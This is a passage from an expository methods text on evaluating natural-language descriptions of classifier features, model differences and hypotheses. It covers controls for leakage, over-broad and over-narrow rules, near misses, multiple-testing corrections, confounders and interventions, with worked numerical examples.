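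The later tests *ConSim* and *ALMANACS* avoid this kind of leakage by showing the checker explanations of other cases but never of the one it has to predict. A general rule such as "complains about legroom" also avoids it, because one sentence can't contain the separate answers to 200 reviews. The rule can still reveal what a hidden label stands for, so the classes-as-concepts baseline remains necessary.

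Poché and colleagues recommend including such a baseline whenever the labels are hidden. They also advise experimenters to

- choose more cases where the classifier is wrong, because a checker that merely solves the task will fail on them
- use new or difficult tasks that the checker can't easily solve from what it learned in training
- use several checkers, report each one's results separately and give preference to the better models
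- repeat the test with enough random samples, and report the size of the gain as well as its statistical significance.

### Running the controls and reading them

Four controls cover the problems in this section. All of them use the same cases as the real test.

| Control | What to do | What a score close to the real one means |
|---|---|---|
| Construction only | Predict from position, length, order or number of marks, without the rule or the text | The cases give the outcome away, so rebuild them |
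| No rule | Give the checker everything except the rule | The rule adds little to what the checker knows |
| Shuffled | Give the checker a rule written for something else | The content of the rule makes little difference |
| Label-naming | Replace the rule with the name of the hidden label | The rule may do no more than identify the label |

The construction-only control is a sensible first step because it needs no model and may show that the cases are unusable. In the no-rule control, the checker should keep any labelled examples it has in the real test. Otherwise the gain credited to the rule will include the benefit of the examples.

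A shuffled rule can mislead the checker into scoring worse than it would with no rule, so the fair comparison is with whichever control scores higher. If the airline's checker gets 120 reviews right with the real rule, 112 with no rule and 105 with a shuffled one, the real rule has added eight correct answers, not fifteen. Comparing with a shuffled rule also won't reveal that a rule only names the label, because the shuffled version will name the wrong label and score badly.

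The shuffled and construction-only controls can seem to give conflicting results. In another of Chen's experiments, each passage consisted of four Neuronpedia snippets joined together, which put the strongest activations near the middle of each snippet. Jev scored 0.476 with the right descriptions and 0.021 with shuffled ones, but a shortcut that always predicted the four midpoints scored 0.496. Jev must have relied on the descriptions, since the midpoints were the same whichever description it received. But because predicting the midpoints was enough to score 0.496, Jev's 0.476 is little evidence of how good the descriptions were.

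In the airline example with hidden labels, the checker labels 120 reviews correctly if it uses the legroom rule to assign every complaint about legroom to group A. That is 20 more than with no rule and eight more than with "group A flew economy", which gets 112 right. Only those eight are evidence that the legroom rule is more useful than the name of the cabin.

None of the four controls tests whether the proposer learned the rule from the data. An experimenter can test this by asking for rules without giving any examples, or by swapping the labels on the examples. When Liu and colleagues swapped the labels, the accuracy of the best rules fell only from 68.6 to 65.2 percent. With the examples in a different format, it fell from 67.9 to 67.5 percent. The proposer had mostly based its rules on prior knowledge of the task, even when the examples showed the opposite.

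## How vague and over-broad rules earn high scores

A rule can pass all four of these controls and still be a poor description. If a feature fires only on texts about dogs, the rule "animals" is too broad, but it will help a checker far more than no rule or a shuffled rule about the weather. "Black cat" is too narrow for a feature that fires on all cats. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses examples like these to argue that most bad descriptions are either too broad or too narrow. A rule can also be too vague. "Gives better responses" could describe how one language model differs from another, but the checker must decide what counts as better.

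### The dog feature in numbers

Suppose that, of 1,000 texts, 50 are about dogs and activate the feature, 150 are about other animals, and 800 are about something else. A checker that makes no mistakes would mark the rule "animals" as true of 200 texts and the rule "poodles" as true of 10 of the dog texts.

| Score | "Dogs" | "Animals" | "Poodles" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
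| Precision | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Plain accuracy | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Three quarters of the texts that match the rule "animals" don't activate the feature. The rule's balanced accuracy is still 0.92, because these 150 mistakes are few compared with the 950 texts that don't activate the feature.

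Plain accuracy helps little here, as with any rare outcome. Correlation is low for both bad rules but almost equal, so the experimenter needs precision and recall to tell whether a rule is too broad or too narrow.

The choice of cases matters as much as the choice of score. This is how "animals" does on four sets of cases drawn from the same 1,000 texts:

| Cases | Correct answers | Balanced accuracy | Correlation |
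|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 texts | 850 of 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 25 dog texts and 25 random texts | about 46 of 50 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 50 dog texts and 150 about other animals | 50 of 200 | 0.50 | undefined |
| 50 dog texts only | 50 of 50 | undefined | undefined |

The second set resembles the top-and-random test that OpenAI used for neurons, and it nearly doubles the correlation. In the third set, every negative is another animal, so "animals" is true of every case and does no better than guessing, while "poodles" keeps its balanced accuracy of 0.60. In the last set, "animals" and "contains words" both score perfectly. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that a very common test has this design. People see only the inputs that activate a neuron most and say whether the description fits them, so the test measures only recall.

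### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores for these weaknesses. They started with a neuron and the correct labels for its concept, such as which images contain a dog. In the missing-labels test, they removed about half of the positive labels at random, which imitates a rule that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they roughly doubled the number of positive labels by adding random ones, which imitates a rule that is too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests.

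They counted how often it fell by more than 0.001, using real neurons from image and language models and simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell for more than 90 percent of neurons in every test. These are some of the results for the real neurons:

| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Misses broad rules |
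| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Misses broad rules |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Misses broad rules |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | Misses broad rules |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Misses narrow rules |
| Plain accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Misses both |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |

The other three that passed were

- intersection over union, which divides the number of cases where both the rule and the neuron are positive by the number where at least one is
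- cosine similarity, which resembles correlation but doesn't subtract the averages
- AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall.

Most of the failures come from rarity. Suppose a feature fires on a share p of texts, and a rule picks out all of them plus an equal number of wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy is

1 − p / [2(1 − p)]

If p is 5 percent, balanced accuracy is 0.974. If p is 0.1 percent, it is 0.9995, and the drop from a perfect score is too small to count. The precision is 0.5 in both cases, and the correlation is about 0.7. For neurons that fire on more than 10 percent of inputs, every score except recall passed the simulated extra-labels test. Balanced accuracy is therefore a reasonable choice for the airline reviews, half of which are from economy class, but a poor one for a feature that fires on one text in ten thousand.

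Adding random labels is an artificial way to broaden a description, but the researchers got essentially the same results with real broader categories. They also tested neurons whose function is known, such as the output neuron for one class of image, and measured how well each score ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones. On a scale where guessing gets about 0 and a perfect ranking gets 1, correlation did best at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84) and F1 (0.81). Choosing cases by top-and-random sampling lowered correlation's result to 0.66, just below recall's 0.67.

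Oikarinen and colleagues recommend the five scores that passed, but warn that cosine similarity is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. They regard passing as a minimum requirement. Their tests used correct labels, so the results don't show how any score behaves when the checker makes mistakes or has to interpret a vague rule.

### How often a rule applies and how often it is right

The same trade-off arises when a rule describes how two language models differ. For such rules, Kempf and colleagues replaced Jiang and colleagues' single difference in frequency with two numbers. Their judge reads both models' responses to a prompt, in random order and without knowing which model the rule is about, and decides which response the rule fits better or whether it applies to neither. Then

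frequency = (right + wrong) / all prompts

accuracy = right / (right + wrong)

where "right" counts the prompts on which the judge picks the model that the rule is about, and "wrong" counts those on which it picks the other. The single difference is (right − wrong) / all prompts, which works out as

difference = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

Suppose one rule applies to 10 percent of prompts and always points to the correct model. Another applies to every prompt and is right 55 percent of the time. Both have a difference of 0.1, although the first describes something rare that only one model does and the second describes a slight tendency.

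Kempf and colleagues tested rules about a small Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. These are four of them, shortened, with their results on 500 held-out prompts and the difference worked out from the formula:

| The fine-tuned model... | Accuracy | Frequency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 0.03 |
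| gives advice that is counter-intuitive, potentially harmful or against common best practice | 96.5% | 17.2% | 0.16 |
| gives false or unsupported information | 71.3% | 39.1% | 0.17 |
| gives shorter responses | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.73 |

The harmful-advice rule has by far the smallest difference, although it never pointed to the wrong model and is probably the one a safety team would most want to read. Its 3.4 percent is only 17 prompts, so its true accuracy could be lower than the perfect score suggests. A rule with a true accuracy of 84 percent would still get all 17 right about one time in twenty. The second rule covers much of the same behaviour in looser words. "Counter-intuitive" and "against common best practice" apply to many more responses, which makes the difference about five times as large, so ranking rules by difference would favour the looser wording.

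Kempf and colleagues also had three language models rate how abstract each rule is, from 1 for particular words or punctuation to 5 for broad patterns of behaviour, and averaged the ratings. When they compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both of their methods found that the newer version made more tables. One method's rule described using tables to present organised information and was rated 3.0. The other method's rule described the vertical bars and hyphens that draw a table and was rated 1.33. The two rules had nearly the same accuracy (96.5 and 95.7 percent) and similar frequencies (11.4 and 9.2 percent), so the abstractness ratings capture a difference between them that the predictive scores don't.

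A rule can get a high rating without being good, though. The harmful-advice rule rated 5.0, and the researchers give "produces better responses" as an example of a rule too abstract to be useful. They want rules to be as abstract as possible while still precise enough to test. The rule about tables meets this standard because a simple text search can check it. The search found tables in 0.7 percent of the older version's responses and 13.9 percent of the newer version's, a difference close to the rule's frequency.

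### Rules that leave the content to the checker

A text search can't check the rule "gives better responses". Suppose one model writes the longer response to 90 of 100 prompts. A checker that considers longer responses better will pick that model 90 times, giving the rule an accuracy of 90 percent. A checker that prefers short responses will give the same rule 10 percent. Length predicts the outcome, but the rule doesn't mention it. Precision, recall and correlation can also be high with the first checker, because they are all calculated from the checker's reading of the rule.

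A vague rule scores well only if the checker can read something relevant into it. Paulo and colleagues got a rule about prepositions and articles for a food feature, and it did hardly better than guessing, presumably because nothing in it would lead a checker to think of food.

Even a rule that sounds specific can leave too much to interpretation. Kempf and colleagues asked a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether responses assumed that the user was a woman. Two responses about packing for Morocco recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge decided that only one of them assumed a female user. A second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, disagreed with the first about which of two models made the assumption more often on English prompts. Both judges found low rates and no significant difference between the models, so some of the disagreement was probably due to chance.

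A good test for vagueness is to give the rule to several checkers, either models or crowd workers, and measure how often they disagree. This multiplies the number of checks by the number of checkers, and it can miss a misreading that they share. If every model takes "better" to mean "longer", they will all agree. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement in a similar way. Its system collects descriptions of each feature from three models, scores them with three measures and directs researchers to the features most worth inspecting. It treats agreement as a sign of reliability but adds the scores and the human inspection because the models may share biases. Agreement also doesn't rule out an over-broad description, since three models can easily agree on "animals".

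Another approach is to penalise vague wording directly. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instructs a judge to be conservative about labels such as "things", "terms" or "important words", and to give at most a middling mark to a description that is useful but moderately broad. This is an easy way to remove the worst labels. But the mark then depends partly on the judge's opinion of the wording, and judges' opinions of rules don't always match how well the rules predict.

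### Near misses

The best way to expose a broad rule is to test it on near misses, which are cases that fit or nearly fit the rule but don't have the outcome. For the rule "animals", near misses are texts about cats and horses. Random negatives rarely include them when a feature is rare. Suppose a feature fires on one text in 10,000 and the rule is true of four in 10,000. A sample of 100 random negatives has only about a 3 percent chance of including any of the rule's mistakes, so the rule looks perfect in about 97 percent of tests.

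EleutherAI illustrated the problem in 2024 with a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The rule "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, found that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad, and looked for sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature.

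Near misses can also come from a neighbouring feature, which represents a similar combination of neuron activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each description on up to 50 activating passages and 50 random inactive ones, and separately on up to 50 inactive passages where a neighbouring feature fires. Reporting the two results separately is sensible because the score on random negatives is closer to how the rule would do on ordinary text, while the score on near misses shows whether the rule is specific.

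A language model can also help find counterexamples. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) do this for features labelled "reasoning", which they suspect may respond to words that often accompany reasoning. They also insert such words into other text to see whether the features fire. In 2024, EleutherAI found that models weren't good at writing texts that almost contain a concept, but models have improved a lot since then.

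A related test has a model write texts that fit the rule and then checks whether they activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a feature that Neuronpedia described as web development instructions. Texts written from that description did not activate it at all, while texts written from a narrower description, about the programming language Dart, activated it strongly. Because this test measures precision, it exposes rules that are too broad but misses ones that are too narrow. Texts written from "'stop' after 'don't'" would all activate the feature, without revealing that it also activates on "stop" after "won't".

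Shuffled controls can reveal broad rules too, if the replacement comes from a similar feature. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) describes features of a model that controls a robot and tests the descriptions on video clips. One description of the robot moving an object had an AUC of 0.97, but a shuffled description had 0.92, because other features for the same task had similar descriptions. (With only 24 clips per test, each AUC is uncertain by about 0.2, so this is an illustration and not much more.)

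*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examines how often features share a description, using 722 features labelled by experts. There were only 235 different labels, and 82 percent of the features shared theirs with at least one other. The experts labelled 101 features "plural nouns", although their notes show that some of these differ. For example, one fires in algebra and another in scientific writing. Ordinary detection can't reveal this because it never compares one feature with another, and selecting rules by their detection scores may favour such generic labels.

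McCann proposes a test in which the checker compares two texts, one where only the described feature fires and one where only a similar feature fires. The score is the share of pairs in which the checker picks the first text as the better match for the description. The description "plural nouns" would score about 0.5 against another feature that responds to plural nouns. With eight similar features and four pairs for each, the test takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a single detection score. McCann has not tried it on real descriptions.

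An alternative in the same paper takes less compute. It divides a description's detection score by the number of features that share it, which would cut the score of "plural nouns" by a factor of 101. This penalty is crude because some of the 101 features, which come from two language models and many layers, may fire on the same words, and then no description of when they fire could tell them apart. A proposer could also avoid the penalty by rewording the description as "nouns in the plural".

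### Weak activations, length and exceptions

Near misses don't reveal that a rule is too narrow, because a checker using the rule correctly predicts that they won't activate. The checker gets activating cases wrong when the rule leaves them out, and these are often weaker activations. Paulo and colleagues' test includes weaker activations by using examples from ten levels of activation.

Zhang and Wang also require the checker to predict how strongly a feature activates. Each question presents three texts, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's range, and the checker must use the description to put them in order. Guessing would be right one time in six. They tested this on 80 artificial features, each with a correct description and a wrong one that swapped the middle and high activations. The correct description scored higher on the ranking test for all 80 features.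 It scored higher for 67 when the checker predicted a strength for each text, and for at most 22 on yes-or-no tests. The yes-or-no tests could rarely distinguish the two descriptions because both imply that the feature activates on the same texts.

EleutherAI found that weak activations tend to be less related to what a feature seems to represent, so when a rule is tested on the whole range of activations, even a good one can lose points on cases that no short rule would cover. A proposer that tries to include those cases may also write a rule that is too broad.

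Without a limit on length, a proposer can repair the rule "animals" by adding "except cats, horses, birds and fish", which predicts nearly as well as "dogs" but is a much worse description. Paulo and colleagues believe that shorter rules are generally more useful and want future scores to take length into account. But the shortest rule for the "stop" feature is too broad. The expert labels that McCann studied averaged only three words, which helps explain why so many features shared a label. A penalty for length should therefore be small enough that adding a phrase like "after 'don't' or 'won't'" still raises the score.

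Some exceptions in a rule reflect how a feature actually behaves. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes how training an autoencoder to use few features at once can stop a general feature, such as one for mathematics, from firing when a more specific one, such as algebra, fires. "Mathematics, except algebra" would then predict the general feature better than "mathematics" does, and the simpler rule would be wrong on every near miss taken from the algebra feature. An experimenter needs the exception to predict when the general feature fires, but someone who only wants to know what the feature is about may be better off without it.

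### When the broad rule is the right one

A rule is too broad only if it covers more than the pattern it describes. If a feature fires on all 200 animal texts, "animals" is a perfect rule and "dogs" is too narrow, with a recall of 25 percent. A procedure that always preferred the more specific rule would wrongly choose "dogs". Kempf and colleagues' rule that the fine-tuned Qwen model gives shorter responses applies to most prompts and is still 94 percent accurate. It is also true, since the fine-tuned model's responses averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original model.

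The harmful-advice rule is another case where broad wording is justified. The researchers fine-tuned the model on financial advice, but they wanted to produce harmful behaviour in general. One of the narrower rules said that the model promotes aggressive growth strategies, often in business or finance. Each rule applied to 17 prompts, or 3.4 percent of the total. The narrower rule was right on 14 of its prompts and the harmful-advice rule on all 17. A difference of three prompts is too small to settle which rule is more accurate, but an auditor who kept only the narrower one would not know to look for dangerous advice about anything else.

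## Ruling out chance, confounding and mere correlation

Suppose an analyst at the airline tests 400 rules on held-out reviews and keeps every rule with a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the rule held equally often in both collections. Even if all 400 rules are worthless, about 20 will pass by chance. Using held-out data doesn't prevent this, because each of the 400 tests is another chance for a worthless rule to pass. A rule that didn't pass by chance may still reflect some other difference between the collections, or predict an outcome without helping to produce it.

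### Correcting for the number of rules

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 400 rules it is 0.05 / 400 = 0.000125, which keeps the probability of even one false finding at or below 5 percent. Such a strict threshold also throws out many true rules. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure accepts some false findings but limits their share. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the rule at rank k the limit

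k × q / m

where m is the number of rules and q is the share of false findings that the analyst will tolerate on average. It then finds the last rule that is within its limit, and keeps that rule and all the rules ranked before it. Here are eight rules with q set to 10 percent, next to a Bonferroni correction at the same level:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
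| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.0125 | 0.0375 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.0125 | 0.0500 |
| 5 | 0.058 | 0.0125 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.090 | 0.0125 | 0.0750 |
| 7 | 0.350 | 0.0125 | 0.0875 |
| 8 | 0.700 | 0.0125 | 0.1000 |

An uncorrected threshold of 0.10 would keep six rules, and Bonferroni keeps two. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps five. The third rule's p-value is slightly above its limit, but the method keeps it because rules with larger p-values meet theirs. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds if the tests are independent, and under some common kinds of dependence.

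D5's 3,296 rules had all passed an automatic filter that lets through a worthless rule once in 1,000 tries. If the system proposed sixty rules in each direction for all 675 problems, it tested 81,000, and luck would account for about 81 of those that passed. Luck is therefore a minor problem at this stage compared with the checker's mistakes. Zhong and colleagues could have people test only 21 rules. They hand-picked rules that were relevant, representative, easy for a layperson to judge and likely to reach a small p-value with fewer than 200 texts. Thirteen passed Benjamini–Hochberg at a false-discovery rate of 10 percent, so on average about one of these would be false.

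The other eight failed even though the researchers had expected them to pass. Some may describe real differences that were too small for the sample to detect reliably. With a standard error of 0.05, a rule with a true V of 0.08 would pass only slightly more than half the time. The success rate of 13 in 21 is weak evidence about the remaining 3,275 rules, because the 21 were among the most promising.

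One of the thirteen was that Barack Obama's speeches on immigration argue for fair treatment of immigrants more often than Donald Trump's. Its p-value was about 0.0001 when people judged the texts and 2 × 10⁻⁷³ when the model did. The p-value accounts only for chance in which texts were sampled. If the model is biased towards finding this argument in one speaker's texts, that bias creates a real difference in its judgments, and a larger sample will make the p-value smaller.

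As in the earlier example, a checker with uneven error rates might mark 34 percent of one collection and 26 percent of the other as satisfying a rule that is equally common in both. The p-value for this false difference is about 0.11 with 100 texts from each collection, 10⁻³⁵ with 10,000, and 10⁻⁷³ with 21,400. The p-value doesn't account for the checker's bias, and a p-value from human judgements doesn't account for the judges' bias either.

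### Counting only rules that add something

D5 sometimes returned near-duplicates, such as two differently worded rules about rude staff. Both could pass if tested separately, which would make one finding look like two. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by testing all the rules together.

HypotheSAEs trains a small sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the texts. A regression selects the 20 features that best predict the outcome, and GPT-4o writes a rule describing each one. GPT-4o-mini then applies the 20 rules to held-out texts, and a second regression predicts the outcome from all its answers at once. A rule counts as significant if its coefficient differs from zero with a p-value below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. If two rules are paraphrases, each adds little to the other's predictions in this regression, so they are unlikely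 to both be significant.

The system chooses features before anyone has put them into words, and a poor description could lose what made a feature predictive. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. For an outcome between 0 and 1, let S be the gap in the average outcome between texts that have a feature and texts that don't, or between texts that fit a description and texts that don't. Then

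|S(description) − S(feature)| ≤ [1 − min(precision, recall)] / min(share of texts without the feature, share that don't fit the description)

Suppose a feature has an S of 0.30, its description has a precision and recall of 0.9, and 95 percent of texts lack the feature. The description's S is lower than the feature's by at most 0.1 / 0.95, or about 0.105, so it is at least 0.195.

HypotheSAEs produced 60 rules across three datasets, which paired news headlines with clicks, restaurant reviews with star ratings, and speeches in the US Congress with the speaker's party. Of these rules, 45 were significant, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three other methods. The difference was largest for headlines, where HypotheSAEs had 15 significant rules and the next-best method had five. For example, headlines that mentioned surprise or shock tended to get more clicks, and headlines with questions addressed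 to the reader tended to get fewer. None of the 15 rules was a strong predictor alone, with AUCs from 0.51 to 0.58. All 20 headline rules together reached 0.69.

A joint regression can also show whether a rule adds to what is already known. For the speeches, Movva and colleagues had the system write 100 rules, of which 33 were significant. They then added counts of 300 phrases that economists had earlier published as marking a speaker as Republican or Democratic. With these counts in the regression, 28 of the 33 rules remained significant, and the AUC rose from 0.61 with the phrases alone to 0.74 with the rules added. But a rule's result depends on which other rules are in the regression, so a true rule can fail to reach significance because it overlaps with another true one.

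Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, tests about 10,000 features at once, often with only a few hundred texts. Under a Bonferroni correction, a feature's p-value would have to be below 0.000005. Bonferroni is this strict partly because it has to be valid for any dependence between the tests, so Carlson uses a resampling procedure that accounts for the actual dependence. The procedure also limits the probability of k or more false findings, for a k the researcher chooses. With k set to 5, the probability of five or more false findings stays below 5 percent, though there may still be up to four.

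Carlson's features come from an existing autoencoder, so no proposer looks at the data and then suggests what to test. A language model describes only the features that pass, and a separate test on held-out texts scores the descriptions. A bad description would therefore mislabel a real difference but couldn't create one.

### Asking what else differs

None of these corrections would remove the rule that Republicans in Congress say "I ask unanimous consent" more often than Democrats, because the pattern is real and would appear again in any similar sample of speeches. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta et al., 2026) uses this rule to show what a prediction test can miss.

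Their system, ExperiGen, has two language-model agents. The first proposes a rule. The second decides what to measure, writes and runs the statistical tests, and reports back, and the first then revises the rule or asks for another test. For this phrase, the exchange took six rounds:

1. The phrase predicted a Republican speaker, with a coefficient of 0.30 (about 35 percent higher odds) and a p-value below 0.001.
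2. It came mostly from members with a procedural role, who use it to speed up routine business.
3. Members of the majority party used it about 3.2 times as often as members of the minority.
4. About 95 percent of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority.
5. With majority status in the regression, the coefficient for party fell to 0.02, while the one for majority status was 0.28.
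6. In the 103rd Congress, which had a Democratic majority, Democrats used the phrase more often.

The phrase marks the party in control, and a rule based on it would point to the wrong party after a change of majority. The researchers could run the last two rounds only because they had speeches from other sessions. If every speech had come from a session with a Republican majority, all the Republicans would have been in the majority and all the Democrats in the minority, so no regression could have separated the two explanations.

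Other rules still hold after such controls. On a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds, replies posted within the first hour succeeded 18.4 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent for those posted after a week. The coefficient for timing hardly changed when ExperiGen controlled for twelve measures of a reply's quality (from −0.88 to −0.92), or when it also left out replies that came after the original poster had probably stopped reading (−0.89). This still doesn't prove that replying sooner is more persuasive, because people may reply fastest to the posters who seem easiest to convince, and nobody had measured that.

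ExperiGen found 20 significant rules in the speeches, and HypotheSAEs found 12. When data scientists reviewed the accepted rules, they rejected fewer than 5 percent of ExperiGen's and 20 to 25 percent of those from earlier methods. These percentages can come from small counts. For the speeches, one of ExperiGen's 23 rules and three of HypotheSAEs' 18 were spurious, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

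A set of rules can predict well as a whole even when few of the individual rules are significant. When Sengupta and colleagues replaced the statistical tests with a requirement of 60 percent accuracy, the number of significant rules fell from 16 to 5 for fake hotel reviews and from 18 to 5 for headlines. Accuracy on data from new sources fell much less, from 85.1 to 80.3 percent for reviews and from 65.2 to 62.7 percent for headlines.

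There are two reasons to be cautious about ExperiGen's own tests. First, it applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of rounds spent on each idea, but not for the number of ideas. If it started from 30 worthless ideas, each with a 5 percent chance of passing, it would accept 1.5 on average. (The counts of significant rules come from a separate joint regression on held-out data.) Second, the agent that runs the tests makes mistakes. Given 20 hypotheses from published studies, ExperiGen's default model correctly validated 70 percent of the easy ones and 50 percent of the hard ones. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3, correctly validated 90 and 70 percent.

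### Conditioning on topic, length or date

Majority status is a confounder, a third factor connected with both the rule and the outcome. Topic, length and date are common ones when comparing texts. Suppose the airline finds that first-class reviews mention sleep more often than economy reviews, and that most of its first-class reviews come from long flights:

| Mentions sleep | Short flights | Long flights | All flights |
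|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 1 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 25 of 100 |
| Economy | 4 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 10 of 100 |

V is 0.15 over all flights. In every cabin, 5 percent of reviews of short flights and 30 percent of reviews of long flights mention sleep. Conditioning on flight length, which means comparing the cabins separately for short and long flights, therefore gives a difference of zero for both. The rule would still predict cabin class on held-out reviews, because they have the same mix of flights.

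Existing methods look for rules that separate the collections as a whole, so a confounder can affect which candidates are proposed, before any are tested. In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai change how HypotheSAEs selects its features. The researcher names covariates (facts about each text, such as its topic or date), which divide the texts into groups.

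The first method subtracts the group average from each feature and from the outcome, then runs the regression on what is left. In the airline example, this removes the effect of flight length and leaves no connection between sleep and cabin class. The method also gives more weight to texts from small groups, so that large groups don't dominate the result. It assumes that a difference has the same direction in every group. The second method drops this assumption by adding the product of each feature and each covariate to the regression. It can then select a feature that matters in only one group, or one whose effect reverses between groups.

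The researchers planted known differences in summaries of bills from the US Congress. In one test, they wanted the differences within three social-policy topics, and made these topics rarer and rarer in one of the two collections. In the other, a set of subtopics belonged to collection A before 2011 and to collection B afterwards, so the overall difference cancelled out. A language model rated each result as the same as the planted difference (1), related to it (0.5) or distinct (0). These are the averages over ten runs:

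| Method | Topics at 50% | At 35% | At 20% | Direction reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs' selection | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Subtracting averages and reweighting | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Adding products | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Language model shown texts and covariates | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Describing arbitrary groups of texts | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
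| Describing the correct groups of texts | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Each method did best on the problem it was designed for and no better than the original on the other, so researchers have to know which problem their data have. Showing the covariates to a language model worked less well than putting them in the regression. In the first test, the comparison with HypotheSAEs' selection slightly favors the new methods, because they got the three topics to search from the covariates.

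Experts then rated rules for two real datasets. For the congressional speeches, the covariate was whether a speech discussed policy or procedure. For transcripts of maths lessons, the outcome was how well the teacher dealt with pupils' errors, and the covariate was how much time was spent managing behaviour. On the lessons, the original selection produced a rule about using management language to enforce compliance, while the new method produced one about having pupils explain concepts to one another in small groups. On average, the experts rated the new method's distinctive rules 3.10 out of 5 for helpfulness and the original's 2.50. This is only weak support for the new method, because each average covers five rules, with two experts rating each rule.

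Procedural talk remained prominent in the speeches even with the new method. This makes sense if the majority party makes more of the procedural requests, because comparing procedural speeches with each other doesn't remove that difference. Control of Congress was the covariate that mattered there. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't identify which covariates matter, correct for missing ones or support causal claims. Dividing texts by many covariates at once also leaves too few texts in each group to compare.

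Sometimes the confounder is a broader version of the rule. Women's accounts of happy moments mention children or family more often than men's, but Zhong and colleagues point out that women may simply mention people more often. Comparing only the accounts that mention other people would test this.

### Changing one thing and watching the result

An experimenter who can change one thing and leave the rest alone doesn't need a list of confounders. Zhong and colleagues did this in 2022 when they tested a spam classifier on ten research messages, with and without links. The classifier labelled all ten as spam when they had links and none when they didn't. Its 99 percent accuracy on messages from its training dataset doesn't alone show whether it relied on links, because it could have recognised phrases about prizes and free offers, which tend to appear in the same messages.

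The researchers compared each message with the same message after its links were removed, so topic, style and author couldn't explain the change in label. Ten messages are a small sample, but if removing links changed the label for fewer than about 74 percent of such messages, all ten labels would change less than 5 percent of the time. Testing on more held-out spam from the same dataset couldn't have isolated the effect of links, because they would still have appeared alongside the other signs of spam.

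The test shows what the classifier responds to. It doesn't show that links make a message spam, and all ten messages were clearly harmless.

Intervening on people is harder, but websites can do it by showing visitors different pages at random. ExperiGen found that horizontally centred sign-up forms with a soft shadow around them had 3.8 times the sign-up rate of other forms. Sengupta and colleagues tested this with a large consumer brand, sending half the traffic to the existing design and half to a new one. The new design produced 15,100 sign-ups and the old one 3,400, an increase of 344 percent. The better forms in the earlier data might have been on pages with keener visitors, but random assignment rules out that explanation for the increase. The test compared whole designs, though, so it doesn't show how much the shadow contributed.

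### Changing the neuron that a rule describes

"This neuron responds to years" can mean that the neuron is active when a year appears, or that the model uses the neuron to handle years. Activations on held-out text can test only the first claim. Huang and colleagues tested both kinds of claim for OpenAI's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL.

Their stricter, observational test gave 300 high-scoring descriptions a precision of 64 percent and a recall of 50 percent. To measure precision, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired. To measure recall, the researchers searched a large body of text for tokens that made the neuron fire, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fit the description. One neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

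The descriptions did contain some information. Their average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons. But among these descriptions, which had all scored at least 0.8 on OpenAI's original measure, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, so a higher score didn't indicate a better description. The narrow range of scores may be part of the reason.

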